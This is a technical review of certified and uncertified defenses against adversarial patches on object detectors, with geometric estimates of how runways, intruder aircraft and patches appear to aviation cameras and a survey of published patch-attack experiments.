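Many objects in these collections are smaller than the patch. According to Xiang and colleagues, 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects cover less than 1% of the image. An attacker can simply hide most of these behind the patch, and no detector could then find them. Xiang and Mittal give a comparable figure for KITTI, where 44.6% of objects cover less than 0.6% of the image. (They also put 15.2% of VOC objects below 0.6%, which doesn't fit with 9.7% below 1%, so the two papers must have counted or measured the objects differently.)

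Larger objects are easier to certify against patches in all three locations, and the effect of size is strongest for over-patches. DetectorGuard's results by class fit this pattern. Dogs tend to fill much of the picture, and DetectorGuard certified about 60% of the dogs in VOC against close-patches, compared with an average of about 20% for all classes.

KITTI has the highest certified recall against far-patches and the lowest against over-patches, which makes it the most instructive of the three benchmarks for aviation. Its images are more than three times as wide as they are high, so a square patch covering 1% of the image is about 18% of its height, taller than most cars further down the street. The detector handles these small cars well when the patch is elsewhere, even with half the scene blank, but a patch on the car often leaves nothing to detect. Patch fraction is therefore a poor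 measure of difficulty unless the shape of the image and the size of the object are also known.

Xiang and colleagues also raised the IoA threshold T, so that the output had to cover a larger share of the object. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. The averages look worse than they are, because with the default settings no object can have a certificate for a T of 0.6 or more. Dividing by 0.6 gives the average over the range in which certificates are possible:

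| | T = 0 | Average for T from 0 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Far-patch | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| Close-patch | 46.7% | 42.8% |
| Over-patch | 18.0% | 7.3% |

Against far-patches, the average is almost equal to the value at T = 0, so nearly every object certified for "any overlap" must also be certified for overlaps close to 60%. For a runway with a patch well off to the side, the guarantee would usually be strong enough to set a sensible crop around the box. For over-patches, most certificates disappear as the threshold rises, and those that remain at T = 0 may guarantee only a sliver of the object.

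### Running time

Xiang and colleagues timed ObjectSeeker with 10 lines in each direction, which means 40 masked images instead of the default 120. On VOC images enlarged to 1,280 pixels, it took 770.6 milliseconds per image on one Nvidia RTX A4000 workstation graphics card and 117.4 milliseconds on eight, since the cards can process different masked images at the same time. Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut the time on eight cards to 39.6 milliseconds, or 25 images a second.

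If each pass takes the same time, the default setting would take about 2.3 seconds on one card, during which an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s flies 160 m. Eight cards would reduce this to roughly a third of a second, but eight cards of this type can draw more than a kilowatt, a considerable load for equipment on a small aircraft.

Reducing the image size from 1,280 to 640 pixels barely changed certified recall on VOC, which went from 58.8% to 58.4%, but reducing it to 320 lowered recall to 41.2%. VOC photographs are typically only about 500 pixels wide, so an image size of 640 discards no detail, while 320 does. Images from an aviation camera, which are several thousand pixels wide, would already lose detail at 640, and distant aircraft would be the first objects to disappear.

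The 58.8% also appears to be for far-patches. Against these, 10 lines work nearly as well as 30, because lines spaced 9% of the image apart still leave one between the patch and the object. Over-patches require finer spacing, so the fast configuration is best suited to far-patches, the easiest threat.

DetectorGuard is much faster. YOLOv4 took 54.0 milliseconds per VOC image and the robust classifier took 48.5, so running them in parallel on two GPUs took 54.2 milliseconds. DetectorGuard had the higher certified recall of the two defenses when running time was limited to less than about 20 times the base detector's. Both papers suggest running the defense on only some video frames, which would also reduce the number of false alerts.

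### Tests with actual patches

Certified recall is a lower limit, so performance against any particular attack can be much better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested both certified defenses, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, with real patches placed on people. The T-SEA attack reduced an undefended YOLOv3 detector's AP for people to 32.2%. Under the same attack, AP was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 68.5% with DetectorGuard. A second patch lowered both defended scores by less than half a percentage point.

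The best uncertified defense in this comparison, NutNet, kept an AP of 87.4%. Part of the gap may come from how AP scores partial boxes. When a patch covers someone's chest, ObjectSeeker may return a box around the head and shoulders, which satisfies its certificate but counts as an error for AP at an IoU of 0.5. T-SEA is also designed to attack the detector, not to get around the defense. Most of the uncertified defenses became considerably weaker when the same study used attacks designed against each one.

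A certificate covers only attacks within its threat model, though. *Adversarial Background*, a poster on automated driving by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, replaced the single patch with a texture covering the full scene. The texture lowered the recall of a YOLOv5 person detector by 43 points without a defense and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker running. It is surprising that the defense helped at all, because every mask leaves half of the texture in view.

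The 2025 poster still describes ObjectSeeker as the state of the art. The closest newer work is *PatchDEMUX*, a certified defense that lists the objects in an image without locating them. On COCO, its clean AP is 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended model, a much larger drop than ObjectSeeker's. Its certified AP is 44.9% on COCO and 56.0% on VOC. These scores measure whole-image labels, so they aren't comparable with a box detector's AP, but the certificate limits false positives as well as misses. When a landing system has to decide whether a runway is in view at all, this is closer to what it needs than a certificate against hiding alone.

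### From everyday photographs to aviation images

The effects of patch size and position on ObjectSeeker follow from geometry and should hold for any camera. The percentages may not, because they depend on how well a detector recognizes an object in a half-blank image.

Everyday objects can often be identified from a single part, such as a wheel or a dog's head. A runway has distinctive threshold markings, but a strip from the middle of one may look like a taxiway or a road. The masks add long straight edges of their own and can hide the horizon and the surrounding airfield. An aircraft only a few pixels wide has no recognizable parts at all. The aeroplanes in VOC are typically large in the frame and photographed from the ground at an airport or air show.

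Other differences favour aviation. A detector with a single class can't confuse labels, which accounts for some of the failed certificates on multi-class benchmarks. When Xiang and colleagues dropped the label guarantee, ObjectSeeker's certified recall against far-patches rose by 3.0 points on VOC, which has 20 classes, but by only 0.3 on KITTI, which has three. Certified recall on VOC also rose roughly in step with clean recall, so a detector that finds nearly every runway on clean images would probably have higher certified recall than one that finds 80% of objects. ObjectSeeker's detectors had no special training. Training on partly blanked-out images might help a runway detector, as it helped PatchCleanser's classifiers.

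The false-alert rates and the small losses of AP are harder to transfer. Nearly all the photographs contain at least one object, whereas an intruder detector's input is empty sky for most of a flight. Over thousands of empty frames, rare errors on clouds or terrain could produce more false detections than there are real intruders, and AP on VOC would not reveal this.

The tests also treat every photograph separately. A certified recall of 60% could mean that six runways in ten are certified in every frame of the approach while the other four are never certified at any distance, or that every runway is certified in six frames out of ten. In the second case, a system that combines frames could make up for the uncertified ones.

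## How large runways, intruders and patches appear in the image

The certified recall figures from general benchmarks are for a patch covering 1% of a photograph. On an approach, a square patch of that size could hide the entire runway until the last few hundred metres. Camera geometry is enough to show this, and it also gives the apparent size of a physical patch seen from the aircraft.

### The runway between 6,000 m and 280 m

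Bougacha and colleagues use images 1,024 pixels wide and high for LARD 2.0, with a field of view of 60° in both directions. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, the focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view:

f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels

An object S metres wide that faces the camera at a distance of R metres appears f × S / R pixels wide.

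Take a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long. The aircraft is on the extended centreline with its wings level, on a 3° path aimed 305 m past the threshold. At a distance D before the threshold, its height in metres is

h = (D + 305) × tan 3°

On level ground, a point x metres ahead appears f × h / x pixels below the horizon. The near end of the runway is at x = D and the far end at x = D + 3,000, so the runway's box measures

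width = 45 × f / D

height = f × h × (1/D − 1/(D + 3,000))

At 3,000 m, for example, the aircraft is 173 m above the ground. The threshold appears 51 pixels below the horizon and the far end 26 pixels below it, so the box is 26 pixels high and 13 pixels wide.

| Distance to threshold | Runway's box (width × height, pixels) | Share of the image | Width of a 1% square patch, in runway widths |
|---|---|---|---|
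| 6,000 m | 7 × 16 | 0.01% | 15 |
| 4,500 m | 9 × 20 | 0.02% | 12 |
| 3,000 m | 13 × 26 | 0.03% | 7.7 |
| 2,000 m | 20 × 32 | 0.06% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 m | 40 × 45 | 0.17% | 2.6 |
| 500 m | 80 × 64 | 0.49% | 1.3 |
| 280 m | 142 × 89 | 1.2% | 0.7 |

A square patch covering 1% of this image is 102 pixels wide. It can hide the whole box until the aircraft is 390 m from the threshold, where the runway becomes wider than the patch. At 70 m/s, the aircraft reaches the 280 m point only 1.6 seconds later. The patch still has a larger area than the box until about 315 m.

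### Roll, yaw and sideways offset

Real approaches vary in position and attitude, and LARD 2.0 includes a range of both. Most of these variations enlarge the runway's bounding box, because an upright rectangle fits a long, thin shape most tightly when the shape is also upright.

- **Roll.** Between 6,000 m and 4,500 m, LARD 2.0 allows up to 30° of roll. At 6,000 m, this turns the 7 by 16 pixel box into one of about 13 by 17 pixels, twice the area. Close to the runway the limit is 10°, which enlarges the box at 280 m by about 12%.
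- **Sideways offset.** The aircraft may be up to 3° to one side of the centreline, measured from the threshold. At 6,000 m, that is 314 m. The runway then runs diagonally across the image, and its box grows to about 21 by 16 pixels, three times the original area. At 280 m, the same angle makes no difference, because the far end still lies within the columns of the near end.
- **Yaw.** Turning the nose away from the runway moves it towards the edge of the image, where a flat image stretches objects. At the limit of 24°, the box at 6,000 m grows by about 30%.

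Pitch changes the box by only a few percent, and the steepness of the path has a larger effect. LARD 2.0 allows path angles between 1.8° and 5.2°. On the shallowest path, the runway is 10 pixels high from 6,000 m away.

Even the tripled box covers only 0.03% of the image, so the distant runway is still far smaller than a 1% patch. But the offset changes what counts as a patch on the object. At 6,000 m, an aligned runway fills 83% of its box, but with the 3° offset it fills only 26%, and the rest is the ground on either side. A tarpaulin on the grass beside the runway could therefore be an over-patch from one position and a close-patch from another.

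The first LARD dataset suggests that such slanted views are common. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2025) reports that most runways fill between 20% and 80% of their boxes. Most boxes are also between 0.5 and 1.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 2.4 times for the aligned runway at 6,000 m.

### More pixels, same fraction

The images in the first LARD dataset are much larger, at 2,448 by 2,648 pixels, and the vast majority of the boxes exceed 25 by 25 pixels. A box of that size covers just under 0.01% of the image, about the same share as the 7-pixel-wide runway at 6,000 m in LARD 2.0.

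A higher resolution gives the detector more detail without changing the patch fraction, since the patch and the runway gain pixels in the same proportion. A narrower field of view enlarges everything in the scene, so the runway and any patch near it fill more of the image, but their sizes relative to each other stay the same.

The extra pixels are lost if the detector shrinks its input. At 640 pixels, a 25-pixel box from the first LARD dataset would be about 6 pixels wide. In *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) raised the input size from 640 to 1,280 pixels without retraining, and the average precision (AP) on real landing images increased from 57.8% to 70.7%. The time per image rose from 6.5 to 21.8 milliseconds on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to carry on board. At the larger size, ObjectSeeker's default of 121 detector passes would take about 2.6 seconds per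 image if the computer ran them one after another.

The images in LARD 2.0 stop at 280 m, just before the runway becomes large. If the aircraft stayed on the 3° path, the runway's bounding box would cover 7% of the image at 100 m and almost 40% at 40 m, where the near corners reach the image edges. Flying from 280 m to 40 m takes about three and a half seconds.

Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, used real approach images from Airbus that do include this phase. The images were taken from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it, by day and night and in varied weather. Of the 683 test images, 22% show fewer than three of the runway's corners, but all show at least three of its five main lines (the four edges and the centreline). A network that detected only corners found three or more with sufficient accuracy in 71.3% of the images. Adding lines raised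 this to 99.3%. A large box therefore doesn't guarantee that the later stages have what they need, since the corners may be out of view.

### How well runway detectors do on clean images

Bougacha and colleagues' YOLOv8 detector has an AP of 96.7% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 81.2% at 0.75, and 69.7% averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The test images show airports that were absent from the training data.

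Distant runways probably account for much of the drop at stricter IoU thresholds. At 6,000 m, the runway is 7 pixels wide, so a predicted box of the right size that is one pixel too far left has an IoU of 0.74 and fails at the 0.75 threshold. At 280 m, the same error leaves an IoU of 0.99. LARD 2.0 takes equal numbers of images from three stretches of the approach, two of which lie beyond 2,500 m, where an aligned runway is less than 16 pixels wide. The researchers leave an analysis by distance to future work.

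Measured performance also depends on which runways count as correct detections. LARD 2.0 also labels runways that the camera sees from slightly outside the permitted approach cone. A detector trained only on runways seen from inside the cone found 57% of these, and one trained on both kinds found 95%. But when only runways seen from inside the cone counted as correct, the second detector's AP at a threshold of 0.5 fell to 87.0%, because its additional boxes became false positives. Even without an attack, a landing system would need a rule for choosing among the boxes.

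All of these images are synthetic. Li and colleagues trained a modified YOLOv8 on the synthetic images of the first LARD dataset and tested it on both synthetic images and real landing footage. Its AP, averaged over the same IoU thresholds, was 76.0% on synthetic images, 61.1% on ordinary real images and 41.3% on difficult real images, including those taken in rain, snow, fog and low light.

Accuracy fell quickly with distance in every test set. Li and colleagues report that their changes raised AP by 683% on ordinary real images taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing. AP cannot exceed 100%, so the unmodified YOLOv8 must have scored below 13% on these images. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s is 5.6 km away 80 seconds before landing, close to the start of the LARD 2.0 approach. The test used 640-pixel inputs, and higher-resolution inputs would help. But a certificate for a runway that the detector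 rarely finds in clean images would be of little use.

### Intruders at different ranges

Aircraft in flight appear even smaller. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector trained on the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which contains 164 hours of flight video from Amazon. The images measure 2,448 by 2,048 pixels, and the labelled objects cover between 4 and 1,000 pixels, or 0.00008% to 0.02% of the image area. The middle half of the recorded distances lies between 600 and 2,000 m.

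*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), which describes AirTrack's successor, gives enough information to work out the focal length needed to calculate sizes. It estimates that an aircraft must span 14 pixels for the detector to track it with 95% probability. With the cameras used, that happens at a distance of 163.2 times the aircraft's frontal diagonal. Multiplying the two numbers gives a focal length of about 2,285 pixels, which agrees with the reported vertical field of view of 48° if the image is 2,048 pixels high.

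The next table applies this focal length to a Cessna Skyhawk seen head-on, with a wingspan of 11 m and a height of 2.7 m. The last column assumes that two such aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 130 m/s, consistent with the speeds that Smyers and colleagues simulate in AVOIDDS.

| Range | Aircraft's box (width × height, pixels) | Share of the image | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
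| 2,000 m | 13 × 3 | 0.0008% | 15 s |
| 1,000 m | 25 × 6 | 0.003% | 8 s |
| 700 m | 36 × 9 | 0.006% | 5 s |
| 500 m | 50 × 12 | 0.012% | 4 s |
| 300 m | 84 × 21 | 0.03% | 2 s |
| 150 m | 168 × 41 | 0.14% | 1 s |

A square patch covering 1% of this image is 224 pixels wide. The Skyhawk appears wider than that from 112 m, less than a second before the collision. With the camera from LARD 2.0, the Skyhawk would be 10 pixels wide at 1,000 m.

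The boxes overstate how much of the aircraft is visible. From the front, a Skyhawk's wing is roughly 20 cm thick, which is less than half a pixel at 1,000 m. The visible part is mainly the fuselage, a blob a few pixels across.

Small drones are harder to see. *LRDDv3* (2026), a dataset for detecting them from up to 200 m away, contains bounding boxes with an area of only 12 pixels. No patch with a recognizable pattern would fit on a drone that appears this small.

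### How well intruder detectors do on clean images

The accuracy of the AVOIDDS baseline, a YOLOv8 detector from 2023, depends strongly on range. Its AP is 97.9% within 150 m, 94.2% between 150 and 500 m, and 71.4% beyond 500 m. Recall falls from 98.3% to 96.0% and then to 81.8% over the same ranges, while precision stays above 99%. AP also depends on the size of the aircraft. It is 98.3% for the Boeing 737-800 and 75.0% for the Skyhawk.

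These figures come from simulated images, and 63% of the dataset shows the intruder within 500 m. At 130 m/s, 500 m leaves less than four seconds to climb or descend, so the scores at short range are the least useful for avoiding a collision.

AirTrack deals with more distant aircraft and finds fewer of them in any single image, with 99.2% precision and 46.3% recall. In 96.4% of encounters, it still met the requirement to track the other aircraft continuously for at least three seconds before the distance fell below 2,000 feet (610 m). The probability of tracking the aircraft stayed above 95% at ranges up to 700 m.

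False detections were rare, at 0.0018 per image, but at ten images a second that is about one a minute, not counting any that a defense adds.

Kapoor and colleagues convert the 700 m range into their 14-pixel rule by assuming a Bell 407 helicopter with a frontal diagonal of 4.27 m. For a Skyhawk, the rule gives a range of about 1,850 m. This is probably too optimistic, because Ghosh and colleagues measured the 700 m on a dataset with many kinds of aircraft, and a Skyhawk at that distance is already 36 pixels wide. ViSafe's own detector also processes images of 1,224 by 1,024 pixels, in which every aircraft is half as wide.

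The background can matter as much as the range. AirTrack's recall was 59% for aircraft above the horizon and 36% for those below it, which appear against fields and buildings instead of sky. ViSafe adds automatic avoidance manoeuvres, but in simulation the two aircraft still came too close in 605 of 6,000 encounters with the intruder above the horizon and 5,466 of 6,000 with the intruder below it. In real flights, they came too close in none of six encounters with the intruder above the horizon and four of six with the intruder below it.

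Nobody attacked the detector in these tests. Below the horizon, the ordinary detector's misses would limit certified recall before any patch came into play.

### Patches on the ground, on the runway and on the windscreen

The same formulas give the size of a patch in the image. The table gives three examples for the LARD 2.0 camera: an upright board 10 m wide and 10 m high, a 10 m square painted on the runway just past the threshold, and a sticker 5.8 cm wide on a windscreen half a metre in front of the camera. Distances are to the board or to the threshold.

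| Patch | 3,000 m | 1,000 m | 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 10 m board | 3 × 3 pixels (0.0008%) | 9 × 9 pixels (0.0075%) | 32 × 32 pixels (0.1%) |
| 10 m square painted on the runway | 3 × 0.2 pixels (0.00005%) | 9 × 0.6 pixels (0.0005%) | 32 × 3 pixels (0.01%) |
| 5.8 cm sticker on the windscreen | 102 × 102 pixels (1%) | 102 × 102 pixels (1%) | 102 × 102 pixels (1%) |

An upright square board would have to be 346 m on each side to cover 1% of the image from 3,000 m away, and 115 m on each side from 1,000 m. For most of the approach, any patch an attacker could put up near an airport unnoticed would therefore cover a far smaller fraction of the image than the patches in the benchmarks.

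Paint on the runway is less visible than a board because the camera sees it at a very shallow angle. At 3,000 m, the painted square covers about half a pixel, so it can slightly change the brightness of a few pixels but cannot show a pattern. At 280 m, it is 32 pixels wide but only 3 high. An attacker could paint a longer strip, and the near end of the runway would be the best place for it, because from 280 m the first 236 m of a 3,000 m runway take up half the height of its box.

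A patch short of the runway can appear larger in the image than the runway. If the 10 m board stands under the approach path, 500 m before the threshold, it covers 0.75% of the image when the aircraft is 100 m from it, while the runway's box covers 0.37%. The board counts as a close-patch, although the two are about 260 pixels apart vertically, a quarter of the image height. The board starts to leave the bottom of the image when the aircraft is about 80 m from it, and it then covers 1.2% of the image. A certificate for the whole approach would have to allow for this maximum, even though the board exceeds 1% for only a fraction of a second.

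The sticker moves with the camera, so its patch fraction stays the same throughout the flight. A sticker a few centimetres wide is enough to reach 1%. One with a tenth of that area would be 1.8 cm wide and cover 32 by 32 pixels. It could completely hide an aligned runway until the aircraft was about 2 km from the threshold.

An attacker would need access to the aircraft, however, and a camera focused on distant objects would badly blur the sticker. Blur makes it harder to display a precise pattern, but it also spreads the sticker's effect beyond its outline, so a certificate would have to cover the whole blurred area. A mark directly on the lens could tint or dim so much of the image that the mark no longer fits the definition of a patch.

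### Size relative to the object

As on KITTI, patch fraction alone is a poor measure of how hard an attack is to withstand. A patch covering 0.01% of a LARD 2.0 image is 10 pixels square. At 6,000 m from the runway, the patch is wider than the runway and hides well over half of its bounding box. At 280 m, it is one-fourteenth as wide as the runway and leaves nearly all of the runway visible. A certificate for 0.01% patches would be very difficult to obtain at 6,000 m but might be achievable at 280 m.

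The proofs for patches on an object also depend on relative size, and adding more sky to the image doesn't make their conditions easier to meet.

A patch covers more of the image as the aircraft gets closer, but its size relative to the runway or intruder stays the same. As the aircraft flies from 6,000 m to 280 m, the share of the image covered by the painted square grows almost 900-fold, while its width stays at 22% of the runway's width. A panel 1 m square on the nose of a Skyhawk is always one-eleventh as wide as the wingspan. At 500 m, the panel measures less than 5 by 5 pixels, or 0.0004% of the image, yet it may cover most of the fuselage that the detector can see.

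Patch fraction also depends on which image a network receives. AirTrack first searches the full image, then examines crops of 512 by 512 pixels around the four most promising places. If a patch fits inside a crop, its patch fraction is 19 times as large there as in the full image. In the landing pipeline, the second stage receives a crop around the runway's box. At 280 m, the painted square covers 0.01% of the camera image but about 0.8% of a crop that fits the box exactly, close to the 1% used in the benchmarks.

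## Attack experiments on aviation and aerial detectors

Nobody appears to have published a patch attack on a runway detector or on an airborne detector of other aircraft. The closest experiments tested other kinds of attack on runway images, patches on parked aircraft and cars seen from above, and printed patches that one small drone carried in front of another.

### Runway images

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, attacked networks with altered images from the first LARD dataset, which shows runways as a forward-facing camera sees them on approach. They used seven digital attack methods, none of which is a patch attack. Most, such as the fast gradient sign method, make small changes to pixels all over the image. An attacker would need access to the image data to make these changes, whereas a patch only has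 to be in the camera's view.

The study is mainly about federated learning, in which several parties train one shared model without exchanging their images, so one party's data may contain manipulated images that the others never see. The researchers trained their model on pairs of clean and attacked images. Its average error was 19.5% on clean synthetic images and 21.4% on attacked ones. Without the part of the training that deals with attacked images, the error on them was 43.9%.

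Runway networks are therefore vulnerable to digital manipulation, and training them on attacks can undo much of the damage. But the score averages errors in six quantities, including along-track distance and roll, so it doesn't show how often a network would miss the runway. The researchers also trained and tested the networks with the same attack method, and a familiar attack is easier for a model to resist than an unfamiliar one. A patch certificate would not cover these attacks because they aren't confined to a patch.

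### Patches on aircraft seen from above

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues studied whether a patch could hide a parked aircraft from a surveillance drone. The camera points straight down, and the test images come from satellites and Google Earth. The researchers added the patches digitally and did not print any.

They put a patch on or beside every aircraft and compared its effect on the YOLOv2 detector with that of random noise of the same size. They treated YOLOv2's detections in the clean images as the correct answers, so its clean AP is 100% by definition.

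| Patch width and height, as a share of the aircraft's box | Patch area, as a share of the box | AP with random noise (%) | AP with adversarial patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| 10%, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| 20%, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The images are 1,024 pixels wide. On an aircraft 100 pixels across, the smaller patch would measure 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.01% of the image. This patch hides so little of the aircraft that nearly all of its effect must come from the pattern. With the larger patch, about half of the effect comes from hiding part of the aircraft.

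A pattern's effect also depends on its scale. The larger pattern, shrunk to the smaller size, lowered AP by 23.6 points compared with noise, while the pattern designed for that size lowered it by 56.2 points. As an aircraft approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m, a patch near the runway threshold becomes about 21 times wider in the image, so a single pattern may work for only part of the approach.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) ran a similar digital test on ten detectors, again with overhead images of aircraft. Their method, AP-PA, keeps the patch's area in a fixed ratio to the aircraft's box, but they don't report the ratio. With a patch on each aircraft, YOLOv2's AP was 6.3%, compared with 94.2% for random noise, which is the 87.86% drop they highlight. The attack was much less effective on newer detectors, with AP staying at 64%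 to 84% for the five versions of YOLOv5 and at 74% for Swin Transformer.

Against seven of the ten detectors, including Swin Transformer and every version of YOLOv5, patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on it. The smallest YOLOv5 had an AP of 83.9% with the patch on the aircraft and 39.4% with the patch beside it. Adhikari and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested only YOLOv2. AP-PA's patches also worked better on the aircraft against YOLOv2 and two other detectors.

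If runway detectors behave like the newer models, an attacker could place a patch on the grass instead of on the runway. Certified defenses work better against patches outside the object than against patches on it, as ObjectSeeker's results on VOC showed.

Keeping the model secret would help only a little. YOLOv5x had an AP of 73.9% with a patch designed for it, 78.4% with one designed for YOLOv2, and 96.6% with random noise.

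Lian and colleagues also photographed model aircraft with physical patches from several angles and distances. They show examples in which the detector misses the aircraft but give no success rate.

### From digital images to printed patches

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches and tested them on real cars. They captured images of a car park from a drone at 60 m and of a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up.

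One patch was a 1.19 by 0.84 m poster on the car's roof, with about an eighth of the area of a typical car. It covered about 0.05% of the drone's image, by a rough calculation from the lens and sensor size. The alternative was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide.

The researchers measured how far each patch lowered the objectness score, the detector's confidence that an object is present. In digital tests on the street scene, the strips reduced the score by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. When printed, the roof patch worked better than the strips. On two parked cars in sunlight, it reduced the score by 75% and 71%, while the strips reduced it by 57% and 25%. Results also varied widely between cars. In the car park, the roof patch reduced scores by 88% digitally, but by between 25% and 79% when printed.

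Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital tests with the same patch designs. They too conclude that the strips work best digitally and the roof patch in print. However, their printed results are the ones Du and colleagues had already published, so the evidence for this reversal still comes from tests on two cars.

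Which patch is stronger also depends on the score. Woo and Lee report AP as well, which fell from 56.2% on clean images to 7.5% with the strips and 6.0% with the roof patch. By this measure, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test. A random pattern on the roof lowered AP to 20.0%, so hiding part of the car is enough to cause most of the drop.

The roof patch remained effective in simulated rain, fog, snow and changing light. These conditions alone lowered the detector's AP to 34.2%, and adding the patch lowered it to 7.1%.

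Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lose their effect because small errors in placement or viewpoint shift them relative to the car, while a patch on the roof moves with the car. If so, an attacker could rely more on paint on a runway than on boards beside it. But the camera would view the paint at a shallow angle and have trouble seeing it.

### Patches carried by a drone

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne et al., 2023) proposed attaching a patch to a drone so that an attacker could place it anywhere in another drone's view, but tested this only on stored images. Later that year, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba et al., 2023) tested the attack in flight with printed patches.

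The attacks target a very small drone that follows a person. A network estimates the person's position and orientation from 160 by 96 pixel images taken by the drone's forward-facing camera. It doesn't output bounding boxes, so it isn't a detector in the sense used here. Neither paper gives the patch fraction.

The attacker tried to pull the victim along a chosen path that moved up to half a metre to either side. The victim's average distance from that path was 0.57 m when it simply followed a person, 0.47 m when only the attacking drone was in view, and 0.34 m when both were in view. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the last result to the person's movements, which happened to suit the path. The patch distracted the victim, but "kidnapping" overstates the effect.

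Air resistance on the patch kept the attacking drone slow. An aircraft on approach at 70 m/s would pass a drone hovering 500 m ahead in about seven seconds, so flying patches are a more realistic threat to other small drones than to airliners.

The experiment matters for landing systems because the attacked network outputs coordinates that directly steer the aircraft. The key-point stage of a landing pipeline has the same kind of output, and box certificates don't cover it.

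### One patch, limited size, any pixels

Certificates for detectors usually assume that the attacker can place one patch of limited size anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. The experiments suggest that allowing any pixel values gives the attacker too much freedom. Printed patches were less reliable than digital ones and weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes a test of 30 printed patches, photographed with a phone from up to 9 m away. The detector's AP for people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased. A person 9 m away is still much larger in the image than a runway at 3 km. A real attacker must also use the same pattern for many frames, while a certificate allows a new one for each frame.

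Most over-patch certificates would still fail even if the attacker were limited to printable patterns. In the overhead tests, random patterns alone removed about half of the AP for aircraft with the larger patch and nearly two-thirds for cars. The detector has to recognize the object from the part that remains visible, whatever pattern the patch shows.

The usual patch size of 1% of the image is also larger than these attacks needed. A patch covering 1% of the aircraft's bounding box reduced YOLOv2's AP to 37.8%. That patch had enough pixels to show a pattern, but one of the same relative size on a Skyhawk 1,000 m away would measure about 2.5 by 0.6 pixels in the intruder camera's image. The overhead results are therefore weak evidence about distant intruders.

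In other respects, the certificates cover too narrow a range of attacks. The strips around a car are three separate patches, and a single rectangle large enough to contain them would also contain most of the car. A one-patch certificate therefore cannot cover this attack, even with a generous size limit.

Splitting a patch in two seems to weaken the certified guarantee much more than it strengthens the attack. Adhikari and colleagues found that two small patches on an aircraft were no more effective than one with about the same total area. In ObjectSeeker's tests, certified recall fell sharply when two patches replaced one over-patch of the same total area.

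Certificates also exclude patterns that cover the whole object. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested two such patterns on the clothing of computer-generated people. Without a defense, the detector's AP fell from 86.4% to 0.2% with one pattern and 0.3% with the other. In aviation, the equivalent would be an aircraft's paint scheme. A pilot would still see the aircraft plainly, so detection is possible, and excluding these patterns leaves a real gap in the threat model.

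### Removing patches and training against them

Most defenses without certificates use patch removal or adversarial training. Patch removal blanks out, smooths or reconstructs suspicious areas before the detector processes the image. Adversarial training teaches the detector to find objects despite patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested nine uncertified defenses on pictures of people, with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Average AP was 30.7% without a defense, 76.5% with NutNet, 76.1% with PAD and 75.9% with NAPGuard. These three defenses all remove patches, and their worst-case APs were 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9%, respectively. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite only average accuracy at locating patches.

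NutNet took about 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds. On different hardware, ObjectSeeker took about eleven times as long as NutNet even in its faster setting, but DetectorGuard was slightly faster than NutNet. Removing patches can therefore be much faster than running ObjectSeeker, but it has no clear speed advantage over certified defenses in general.

The attacks in this comparison targeted the detectors without accounting for the defenses. Li and colleagues tested several of the same defenses against an attacker who knows how they work. The table shows AP for detecting people, in percent. Both studies used Faster R-CNN, but the attacks and some of the images differ, so only large differences in AP are meaningful.

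| Defense | Attacks on the detector alone, average | Attacks on the detector alone, worst case | Attack designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | – | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 75.5 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 55.9 | 24.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8 | 60.0 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 54.1 | 57.1 |
| PBCAT | – | – | 77.6 |

The defenses that performed best against an unprepared attacker lost the most against a prepared one. LGS, which smooths areas where pixel values change sharply, performed worse than the undefended detector. AD-YOLO, which recognizes patches as an extra class of object much as Ad_YOLO+ does for drones, was hardly better than no defense. This is another reason to be cautious about the test results Gu and colleagues report for Ad_YOLO+.

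PBCAT adversarially trains the detector on images where about half of the objects have a patch somewhere in their box and faint noise covers the whole image. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4%, no better than the undefended detector, but adding the noise raised it to 72.8%. Choosing the most harmful parts of each patch raised it further, to 77.6%. Against the two clothing patterns, PBCAT had APs of 60.2% and 56.4%, while none of the patch-removal defenses exceeded 5%.

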